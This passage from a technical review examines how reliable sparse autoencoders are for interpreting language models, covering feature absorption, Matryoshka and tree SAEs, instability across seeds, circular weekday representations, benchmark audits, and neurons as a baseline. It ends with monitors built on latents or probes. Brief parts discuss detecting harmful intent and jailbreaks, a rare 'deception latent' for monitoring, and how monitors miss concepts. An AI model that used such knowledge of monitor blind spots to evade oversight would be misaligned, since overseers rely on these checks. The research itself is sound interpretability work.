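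Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Even among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores in one of the largest SAEs, 82 fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. Human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the original examples, nearly as high as the 83% for real examples.

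Tian and colleagues computed these averages after excluding rare latents and those that needed a long context to fire, which removed 51% of latents in the 65,000-latent SAEs and 79% in the largest ones. The test can also miss absorption. If an S latent never fires on "snake", none of the example texts will show it firing there, so the language model may never write a sentence about snakes. A latent can therefore have a sensitivity of 0.9 on texts like the examples but a much lower sensitivity to the concept it is named after.

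### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy for absorption is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. Like the Russian dolls, it contains smaller versions of itself. In the main experiment, its first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation on their own, and so did the first 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. Training adds up the five reconstruction errors:

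loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the developers set L0 directly.

The snake example shows why this helps. Suppose the S latent is among the first 2,048 and the snake latent comes later. On the token "snake", the smallest dictionary must approximate a + b without the snake latent. Its squared error is ‖b‖² = 1 if the S latent fires and ‖a + b‖² = 2 if it does not. Absorption still means one fewer active latent, but it now increases the error of every nested dictionary that has the S latent and lacks the snake latent. If the two latents belong to the same group, every nested dictionary has both or neither, so the loss does not discourage absorption.

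At an L0 of 40 on Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAE's absorption rate was 0.05, against 0.49 for the standard SAE. It used about one latent per first letter, while the standard SAE used three. Its latents also did better in tests of whether removing one concept left others intact. But it explained 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. When Bussmann and colleagues put each SAE's reconstruction back into the model, the loss was about the same at higher values of L0. These drawbacks are acceptable for most purposes, but Matryoshka SAEs solve only part of the problem, since Tian and colleagues found that their average sensitivity also falls as they get wider.

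*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, some far more common than others. Matryoshka, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs (BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents across a batch) recovered only 7–9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43%. The Matryoshka SAE found a few more of the moderately common directions than the others but missed some of the most common ones. The artificial concepts occurred independently, so the test gave Matryoshka SAEs no hierarchy to exploit. The result counts against the idea that Matryoshka SAEs recover true concepts in general, but it doesn't affect the evidence that they reduce absorption.

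Others have tried to improve the hierarchy of latents. *SAE++* (2026) argues that a mistake in an early Matryoshka latent carries into every larger dictionary that reuses that latent, and proposes separate directions for each level. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) assigns each specific latent a parent and lets it fire only when the parent does. Tree SAEs matched or beat earlier designs on absorption and splitting at many sizes.

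Cao and colleagues also show that two latents firing together is weak evidence of a hierarchy. In one SAE, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" fired faintly on "Republican" and "Democrat", so it looked like the parent of the latent for those two words.

### Training runs that disagree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on the same Pythia-160m activations in the same order, changing only the random seed. They paired latents across the two SAEs to make the paired directions as similar as possible. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared by this measure, and 30% were shared for SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3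 8B.

Even across nine seeds, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight SAEs. Unshared latents had lower interpretability scores on average, but some were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another SAE fired on fragments inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so agreement among those SAEs may overstate how stable their latents are.

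Overlap fell when the dictionary grew or when TopK SAEs had more active latents, rose with longer training, and varied with the type of SAE. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 from many seeds and checked how often each latent had a close match in another run. In the main experiment, which used 96 seeds, the average was about 75%. That is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the models, layers, dictionary sizes and matching rules all differ. The table compares some of the SAE types.

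| SAE type | L0 | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of other runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to work at several values of k. Like ReLU, it gains stability but loses some reconstruction quality. Training for longer doesn't remove the instability of TopK SAEs, as the share of latents that almost never recur levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that Matryoshka training doesn't guarantee stability either.

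The latents that almost never recur matter less on average than the rest. They fire on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and more often respond to word fragments or punctuation. Switching them off damaged the model's predictions less than switching off a quarter as many stable latents. But this is again an average, so a particular unstable latent may still be important.

Many unstable latents may be different descriptions of the same region of activation space, just as two people can describe every point on a flat map with different pairs of axes. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs occupy much the same region, even though their individual directions differ. They reproduced the effect by placing 20 artificial concepts in a shared plane. SAEs found the plane but not the original 20 directions. They do not claim that this explains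 every unstable latent. To make latents more stable, they pool latents from several runs, build a new SAE from those that recur most often, and train it briefly. In GPT-2 this improved stability and kept the explained variance close to its original level.

### Which uses suffer

Low sensitivity does the most damage to a detector that relies on one latent. Absorption makes the misses systematic. A general fraud latent could fail to activate on phishing because phishing is common enough to have its own latent, and the detector would then miss phishing every time. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent, no single latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together fitted them and worked on similar prompts, but still did worse than a linear probe on new kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

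Reading latents together helps because absorption moves information without destroying it. In the snake example, the absorbing latent contributes √2 · (a + b)/√2 = a + b, which contains the full S direction. A classifier that sees the whole reconstruction can therefore recover "starts with S" even though the S latent is inactive. A small group of latents may still leave out the absorbing latent. Reading latents in groups also helps with instability when different runs cover the same region with different directions.

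The same hidden component affects edits to the model. Adding the S latent's direction still pushes the model towards S, since that direction is intact. But setting the S latent to zero does nothing on "snake", where that latent was already inactive, and strengthening the snake latent also strengthens "starts with S".

Instability undermines any claim that depends on a particular latent reappearing when the SAE is retrained. A threshold set for latent 6510 does not carry over to a new SAE, where that number may belong to an unrelated latent and the old latent may have no counterpart. Even a finding such as "this model has a latent for court citations" may hold for one seed but not another.

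These flaws matter little to a researcher who only wants hypotheses to test on new data. Training a second SAE from another seed may even help, since it is likely to have some interpretable latents that the first one missed.

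## Concepts that are not single directions

In the snake example, we assumed that "starts with S" has one direction, which a latent can learn well or badly. Some concepts have no single direction. These concepts cause very different amounts of trouble, though people often call them all non-linear.

### Several dimensions, curves and non-linear codes

A multi-dimensional concept takes two or more numbers to state, but it may still be made up of concepts that have one direction each. A place's latitude and longitude, for example, could be two such concepts. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) therefore sets a stricter test. It calls a concept irreducible if no rotation of its axes splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent.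 Dog breeds are reducible if each breed has its own direction, because a dog has only one breed. A circle is irreducible because its two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, limit each other's values.

A curved concept has values that lie on a curve or surface, which researchers call a manifold. For example, one number, the angle, specifies a position on a circle, but the circle itself needs two dimensions. Linear probes can still read that position, because one linear function of the activation can return cos θ and another sin θ. If the seven days of the week sit at the corners of a heptagon, a linear probe can also separate any one day from the other six with a straight line.

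A concept is non-linear in the strict sense when no linear function recovers it. The clearest example comes from small recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to repeat up to nine random symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, stored all the symbols in the same space and used a different scale for each position, much as 472 combines three digits at different scales. No linear function of 472 returns its middle digit; you have to subtract the 400 first. The researchers then tried to swap symbols in these networks. Edits that assumed a separate linear subspace for each position never produced the intended sequence, while edits that matched each position's scale worked 83–87% of the time. Networks with 512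 or more units had a separate subspace for each position.

It is much less clear how often language models represent concepts non-linearly. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compared linear and non-linear probes for social bias in 72 settings across six models. A small neural network beat the linear probe by more than a trivial margin in four settings, and a second non-linear method did so in none. But each setting had only 300 examples, and non-linear probes need more data. Even a win for a non-linear probe wouldn't show that the model represents the concept non-linearly, because a powerful enough probe can compute a concept that the model itself never computed, according to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). Strictly non-linear concepts look uncommon in language models, but the evidence is limited.

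### Testing the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues used SAEs to find their circles. They expected the latents that cover a circle to point in similar directions, so they grouped each dictionary's directions by cosine similarity and rebuilt activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group placed the days of the week around a circle in calendar order. Two other groups did the same for months and for the years of the twentieth century. Out of 1,000 groups, the ones for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on an automatic score for irreducibility.

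A shape in a plot may play no part in what the model does. To test this, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", one for each combination of seven days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts about months. They fitted a linear probe that maps the activation on the day's token to a point on a circle. Then they moved the point to a different day, replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all the prompts, and checked whether the model's answer changed to match. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

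The circle that came from SAE latents also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, edits through it left the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.0 logits (the model's raw scores), compared with 2.6 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When the researchers applied both circles two layers earlier, the SAE circle gave a lead of 2.3, while the fitted circle left the two answers about level. A model that has a circle can't necessarily use it, since GPT-2 has one but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly.

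Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" moved the activation a little towards Sunday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes this. In Llama-3.1-8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted train time by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

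Gupta and colleagues then looked at about 33,000 excerpts of web text. After they removed the shift that each context causes equally in all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters. In these models, the days of the week are better described as seven points arranged in a circle than as a continuous ring. But days are discrete, so this doesn't settle how models represent continuous concepts such as colour or temperature.

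### What an autoencoder does with a circle

Take a concept that does fill a circle evenly, with radius one. Four latents that point up, down, left and right can reconstruct every point perfectly, with two of them active at a time. (Two latents are not enough, because an SAE's strengths cannot be negative.) The alternative is to space n latents evenly around the circle and use only the nearest one for each point. If a point lies at an angle θ from the nearest latent's direction, the best strength for that latent is cos θ, which leaves a squared error of sin² θ. The gap between latents is φ = 2π/n, so θ runs from −φ/2 to φ/2, and the mean squared error is the average of sin² θ over that range:

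error = 1/2 − sin φ / (2φ)

The circle's variance is 1, so this is also the fraction of variance unexplained. It is 6.4% for 7 latents, 1.7% for 14 and 0.4% for 28. Adding latents improves the score but spreads the angle, the single underlying variable, over more of them.

Training can favor the evenly spaced solution. If the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, the four-latent solution has a loss of 2λ, and the evenly spaced one has a loss of λ plus the error. Seven latents therefore give a lower loss than four once λ exceeds 0.064, and 28 do once it exceeds about 0.004. For weekdays, the formula overstates the error because seven latents can point directly at the seven clusters.

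Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on an artificial circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAEs had dozens of latents. They worry that latents used for a common curve are not available for rare concepts. Adding a 29th latent to a circle that already has 28 cuts the error by only about 0.0003, whereas the first latent for a new concept of the same strength removes nearly all of that concept's error. The 29th latent is therefore worthwhile only if the circle occurs more than 3,000 times as often as the new concept. That is a large difference in frequency, but some concepts are rare enough that the latent would go to the circle instead.

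On surfaces with more dimensions, the error falls more slowly as latents are added, so an SAE is more likely to use many latents on one surface. In a simulation with one very common concept whose error fell slowly, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million concepts. But when Michaud and colleagues let the distance from the centre vary, as it does for GPT-2's weekdays, the loss levelled off early and the SAEs didn't cover the shape with ever more latents. They leave open whether real SAEs waste latents this way.

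### The geometry that each architecture assumes

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when the activation lies far enough along one direction, so it fires everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose the activations for "small", "medium" and "large" lie in that order along a line. Any latent that fires on "medium" must also fire on "small" or "large". *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that every SAE architecture assumes something about how concepts are arranged and misses concepts that violate that assumption. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs assume that a flat boundary can separate each concept from all the others. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents active, so each latent fires in a set of wedges. It assumes that concepts differ in angle and, because k is fixed, that they all need the same number of dimensions.

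Hindupur and colleagues first tested this on artificial clusters of points in a plane. They scored latents by F1, which combines precision and sensitivity and equals 1 for a perfect detector. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had latents with an F1 of 1 for a cluster that a straight line could separate from the rest, but none above 0.5 for a cluster closer to the centre that no line could isolate. TopK was mediocre on both. Another test used five clusters with between 6 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension, while ReLU and JumpReLU adapted by using more latents for the larger clusters. Similar problems appeared in a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar and in a vision model.

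Their own design, SpaDE, measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points instead of its position along directions. It scored an F1 of 1 on both clusters in the plane. However, the concepts in these tests never overlapped, whereas a language model's activation is a sum of many concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that each learned point then stands for one particular combination of concepts, so no subset of the points isolates a single concept. When that paper trained SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B, SpaDE explained only about 62% of the variance, compared with roughly 85% or more for the standard types. The original account of the problem is therefore more convincing than SpaDE as a solution. A user who needs "medium" from an ordinary SAE can still combine two latents, one that fires on "medium" and "large" and one that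 fires only on "large".

### Whether groups of latents recover the shape

Bhalla and colleagues also ran the most direct test on a language model. They collected activations from layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B for nine concepts with a natural order or layout, including temperature, age, colour, years and days of the week. They then trained SAEs of five standard types. For each concept, they added latents to a group one at a time, each time choosing the latent that explained the most remaining variance. If a compact group captured the concept's shape, the explained variance would level off once the group had as many latents as the shape has dimensions.

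It levelled off only with far more latents than that. The latents overlapped, partly duplicated one another, and mostly specialised in sections of the shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Among the latents for calendar years, some fired on a particular last digit, while others followed the decade. On artificial data, SAEs came closest to forming compact groups when k was about 4, the number of shapes in each input. A larger k led to dilution. Nobody knows how many shapes each input contains in a real model.

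A group of latents can recover the shape if you know which latents to include. Bhalla and colleagues used labels to choose three latents for days and three for colours, and projecting the activations onto those latents' directions recovered much of the original layout. Finding the group without labels is harder. Grouping latents by similar directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate those for days, colours and temperature, because latents for different parts of a curve may point in quite different directions.

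Grouping latents by their firing patterns worked better. One of the two best methods was an Ising model, which estimates how strongly any two latents tend to fire together or to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. It found groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and a new one for measurement uncertainty in science. Bhalla and colleagues still call such grouping an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing. But groups were more stable than single latents. Different SAEs gave closely matching coordinates to points on the same curve even when their latents didn't match.

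Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, quantified the benefit of grouping. They built artificial activations from 128 known shapes, half straight and half curved, and measured how well each method recovered a shape's contribution (an R² of 1 is perfect).

| Method | R² when shapes occur independently | R² when some tend to occur together |
|---|---|---|
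| Single SAE latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Grouped latents, two methods | 0.60 and 0.65 | 0.41 and 0.59 |
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.77 | 0.77 |

*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) introduced the block-sparse featurizer for vision models, which replaces each latent with a small subspace, or block. In the test, some shapes split across two blocks, even though the blocks had enough dimensions for every shape and the number of active blocks matched the number of shapes in each input.

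### When the shape matters

None of this matters much when the goal is only to detect a topic. In GPT-2, the weekday activations form a cone. The angle around the cone's axis gives the day, and the position along the axis shows how strongly any weekday is present. A latent or linear probe along the axis can therefore detect weekdays in general, as can a rule that fires whenever any day latent fires.

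Reading a quantity is harder. You can't determine the year from a latent that fires on years ending in 7, so you need the whole group of latents or a probe trained for the purpose. Editing a quantity is harder still. If the days are evenly spaced, adding Tuesday's direction to a Monday activation at equal strength gives a point halfway between the two days, at 1.8 times the normal radius, so the edit also has to remove Monday's direction. Gupta and colleagues found that natural text rarely produces activations between days and that the model's later layers are especially sensitive there, so a partial edit could have odd effects.

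In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed single latents from Gemma 2 2B in many contexts and found that few had a consistent effect along one direction of the model's output. Some latents tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, had structured effects, but these usually spanned several directions. Curved concepts are one possible reason, but there may be others.

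Having one latent per day can also make a computation harder to explain, because an account of the weekday prompts may become a list of 49 cases that hides a simple rule. The circle itself can suggest the wrong rule. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B does calendar sums with ordinary base-10 addition, although it represents months and days as circles.

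The flaw most weakens the claim that a dictionary lists everything a model represents. Such a list could count one angle 28 times, and it could omit a concept that is stored within a larger value, like the 7 in 472.

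## Whether latents beat random directions and ordinary neurons

Most claims about SAEs, favourable or unfavourable, rest on a few standard scores. Explained variance measures reconstruction, and an interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's firings from its name. Other tests measure how well a few latents predict a labelled concept, or whether editing them changes one fact without changing others. High scores are evidence of a good dictionary only if bad dictionaries score lower.

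### Dictionaries with random parts

High explained variance is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues made an easier version of their artificial data in which all 3,200 directions were equally common. A BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the directions. The directions were recoverable, since a TopK SAE found 99.9% of them.

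There is no list of true concepts for real models, so on those the researchers compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately restricted ones. One kind had fixed random decoder directions and an encoder trained as usual. Another had a fixed random encoder, so only its firing thresholds and decoder were trained. A third had trainable decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

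The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Prediction is the accuracy of a classifier that identifies a labelled concept, such as a person's profession, using only the best latent or the best five. The editing test copies latents from one word to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris". A good edit makes the model put Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. An edit that does nothing scores about 0.5 because it preserves the language but fails to change the country.

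| SAE | Variance explained | Prediction, one latent | Prediction, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| No skill at all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Interpretability scores were close too, at 0.90 for the ordinary SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random starting values. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores do not prove that an SAE has found meaningful concepts.

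I would not go further and say that trained SAEs are no better than random ones.

No handicapped SAE matches the ordinary one in every column. Counting only the score above 0.5, the SAE with a random decoder keeps 87% of the ordinary SAE's score on one-latent prediction, but only about a quarter of its score on editing. Across all models, layers and handicaps, ordinary SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent prediction and in 20 of 30 on editing. At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, every dictionary scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on editing, so the test could not distinguish good dictionaries from bad ones there.

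The third kind of handicapped SAE is also less random than it sounds. In Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with any given concept. A direction that moves as far as the 0.8 limit allows can reach about 0.6, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Raising the limit to 0.95 reduces that maximum to about 0.31, and the scores then fell slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64 for prediction with one latent and from 0.73 to 0.68 for editing.

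Random parts probably perform this well because both tests use labelled examples to choose the latents. With 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. Searching a large dictionary for a "fraud latent" and reporting the best one is the same kind of search, so a fair comparison would repeat the search in a random dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and found latents that looked interpretable, although the transformers had learned nothing. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, and a latent that fires on one word is easy to name. An interpretable latent may therefore reflect a pattern in the text rather than anything the model learned.

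### Averages over latents

A dictionary's interpretability score is usually a plain average over a sample of its latents. Smith and colleagues warn that such averages can mislead. Suppose 100 unclear latents each fire on half of all tokens and score 0.5, no better than guessing, while 9,900 clear ones each fire on one token in 1,000 and score 0.95. The plain average is about 0.95, but a typical token activates 50 of the unclear latents and only about 10 of the clear ones. Weighting each latent by how often it fires lowers the average to 0.57.

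The weighted score suits someone who wants to interpret whichever latents are active on ordinary text, but it can't show whether a latent for a rare danger is any good. In that dictionary, a deception latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens would get about one six-millionth of the weight, so its quality would have almost no effect on the score. A monitoring team needs separate scores for the latents it will rely on.

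Both averages are also limited by the underlying test, because a clear latent can score low if its explanation is bad. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations* tries to avoid this problem by dropping the explanation.

### An audit of the benchmarks

If a test gives different scores when repeated on the same SAE, a small difference between two SAEs' scores means little. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran six tests from SAEBench, the standard suite, five times each on a single Gemma Scope SAE. Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts to see whether better SAEs got better scores, and tracked scores on a real model during training.

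Two tests, targeted probe perturbation (TPP) and spurious correlation removal (SCR), failed badly. TPP switches off the latents that matter most to a linear probe for one class, such as a profession, and checks that the probes for other classes still work. SCR trains a probe on biased data, for instance where all the doctors are men, and measures how much of the bias disappears when the gender latents are switched off. With 500 latents switched off, both scores fell during training, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. At its standard setting, TPP had no correlation (−0.03) with how closely an SAE's directions matched the true ones. On SCR, a perfect dictionary, built from the true concepts, scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. The evidence that Matryoshka SAEs remove one concept with less damage to others comes from tests of this kind, so it is weaker than the evidence that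 they reduce absorption.

Predicting labelled concepts from a few latents was a better test of SAE quality. For concepts that the SAE could at least partly represent, the test's scores had a correlation of 0.48 to 0.87 with true quality. The most reliable version uses 113 datasets instead of 5. With one latent, it can distinguish two SAEs from a single run of each if their scores differ by 0.004, compared with 0.035 for the 5-dataset version.

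Korznikov and colleagues used the smaller version, and their best handicapped SAE scored only 0.029 below the ordinary one. Averaging over three training runs reduced the noise, but a test this noisy could still hide a real difference.

Similar SAEs are even harder to tell apart. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE three times each and computed 34 scores. Only seven separated the variants with any confidence: four measures of reconstruction, the 113-dataset test with one latent and with five, and the overall editing score. On nine others, a different variant scored best in each of the three rounds of training.

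Chanin could not check interpretability or editing scores against ground truth, because artificial activations have no text to explain and no language model to edit. Interpretability scores are fairly repeatable, and differences above 0.016 are likely to be real, but this doesn't show that the scores measure the right thing.

### Whether interpretable latents steer better

One hope for SAEs is that a latent with a clear meaning also gives clear control over the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* with 90 SAEs across three models, five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. They steered each model by adding latents' directions to its activations while it responded to instructions. A language model then gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the latent's concept, following the instruction and fluency.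 The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

More interpretable SAEs tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.30, which means that the more interpretable SAE of a pair steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 for an L0 of about 50, and disappeared at an L0 above 500.

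The researchers then amplified each latent and chose those that most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Steering scores more than doubled in all three models, for example from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, though that is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. They tried several groups of latents for each SAE and kept the best, so luck may account for some of the gain.

Wang and colleagues report that the link between interpretability and steering vanished after this selection. But they base this on a correlation (−0.07) between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant among the best latents. The study also compares whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a latent with a clear meaning steers better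 than one with a vague meaning. Its practical lesson is to test a latent's effect before relying on it for steering, even if the latent has a good label.

### The case for ordinary neurons

Random directions are a weak baseline. SAEs were supposed to improve on the model's own neurons, which are a stronger baseline, and several studies in 2026 argued that researchers had underrated neurons.

Neurons here are the hidden units of a model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each neuron computes a number, multiplies a fixed output vector by it, and adds the result to the residual stream. Some earlier comparisons with SAEs instead used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, each of which mixes contributions from all the neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the neurons themselves. They looked for circuits,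 small sets of units that account for a particular behaviour, and found that circuits of neurons were as sparse and faithful as circuits of SAE latents.

Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and reports that, in preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixing comes from neurons that began with one concept and expanded from it, as with a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy" and then "do it yourself". In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata calls the account of Qwen3-32B a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as one job.

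In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model sends each token through only some of its blocks of neurons, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

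That test is easy on random text, because even a description that is much too broad will pass. SAEs with nearly random directions scored 0.88 on a similar test. Another of their results is more convincing. When the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description, they repaired 73% of the damage that this method could repair. That figure covers only strong activations, but a vague description would be unlikely to achieve it.

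Shone and Dunlap give a reason why earlier work may have misjudged neurons. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" to the output both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, and an automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

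*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared neurons, which require no dictionary training, with trained tools on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

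If these findings hold up, SAEs lose part of their original purpose. Neurons together reproduce the MLP layer's output exactly, so they leave no reconstruction error. Researchers who use them don't have to choose a dictionary size or worry that a second training run will produce different units. To justify an SAE, they would have to show that its latents do something that a neuron, or a small group of neurons, cannot. Latents might still do so in the residual stream, which also carries what the attention layers add. Readable neurons would not guarantee a complete account, since a concept can still be spread over many of them.

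*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested these claims by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss at 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That is too many for anyone to read per token, even with good descriptions. This is compatible with Arora and colleagues' result, because explaining one behaviour can take far fewer neurons than preserving every prediction.

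The sparsity figure for Goodfire's model also depends on whether one counts a shared expert, which processes every token. Tigges and colleagues left it fully switched on. Counting it raises the share of active neurons kept from 7.8% to about 18%. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% claim.

testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, approaches the matter from the purpose of interpretability, which is partly to explain and anticipate behaviour that nobody expected. Descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail in such situations, so the choice of test prompts matters. The same is true of SAE latents.

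### Which scores can support a claim of fitness

Explained variance can support a claim about average reconstruction on a given kind of text, but not a claim that the latents are the model's own concepts. An average interpretability score supports very little by itself. A score for one latent is more useful, as long as the test includes texts that nearly fit the latent's name and latents from a random dictionary score clearly lower.

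Prediction on many datasets can show that a dictionary isolates labelled concepts, if the same search through neurons and random directions finds no predictors as good. Editing scores can support a claim of causal effect in layers where they are well above 0.5. SCR and TPP should not count for or against an SAE.

The same standards apply to negative results. A low SCR score is no evidence that an SAE is poor, and a tie with a random dictionary means little if the test would have missed a real difference. Negative results on a practical task are harder to dismiss. Smith and colleagues found that linear probes detected harmful intent better than SAEs did. They measured performance on the task itself, so flaws in SAEBench don't undermine that result.

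## Detecting a concept that is already known

Smith and colleagues had labelled examples of the concept they wanted to detect, so they could train a linear probe and compare it directly with an SAE. Many monitoring jobs also involve a known concept with labelled examples, and SAEs have mostly done worse than probes in such comparisons.

### Four monitors

A monitor scores each request and flags those above a threshold. The table shows four simple designs, where z is a latent's strength and w is a set of weights fitted to labelled examples.

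| What the monitor reads | Score on one token |
|---|---|
| One latent | z₁ |
| k latents | w₁z₁ + … + w_k z_k |
| The SAE's reconstruction | w · x̂ |
| The raw activation | w · x |

The monitor on the raw activation is the ordinary linear probe, and it is the only one that can use the error term. The monitor on the reconstruction x̂ uses every active latent. If it does worse than the linear probe, the reconstruction has dropped useful information. If the monitor on k latents does even worse, the concept probably depends on latents outside those k.

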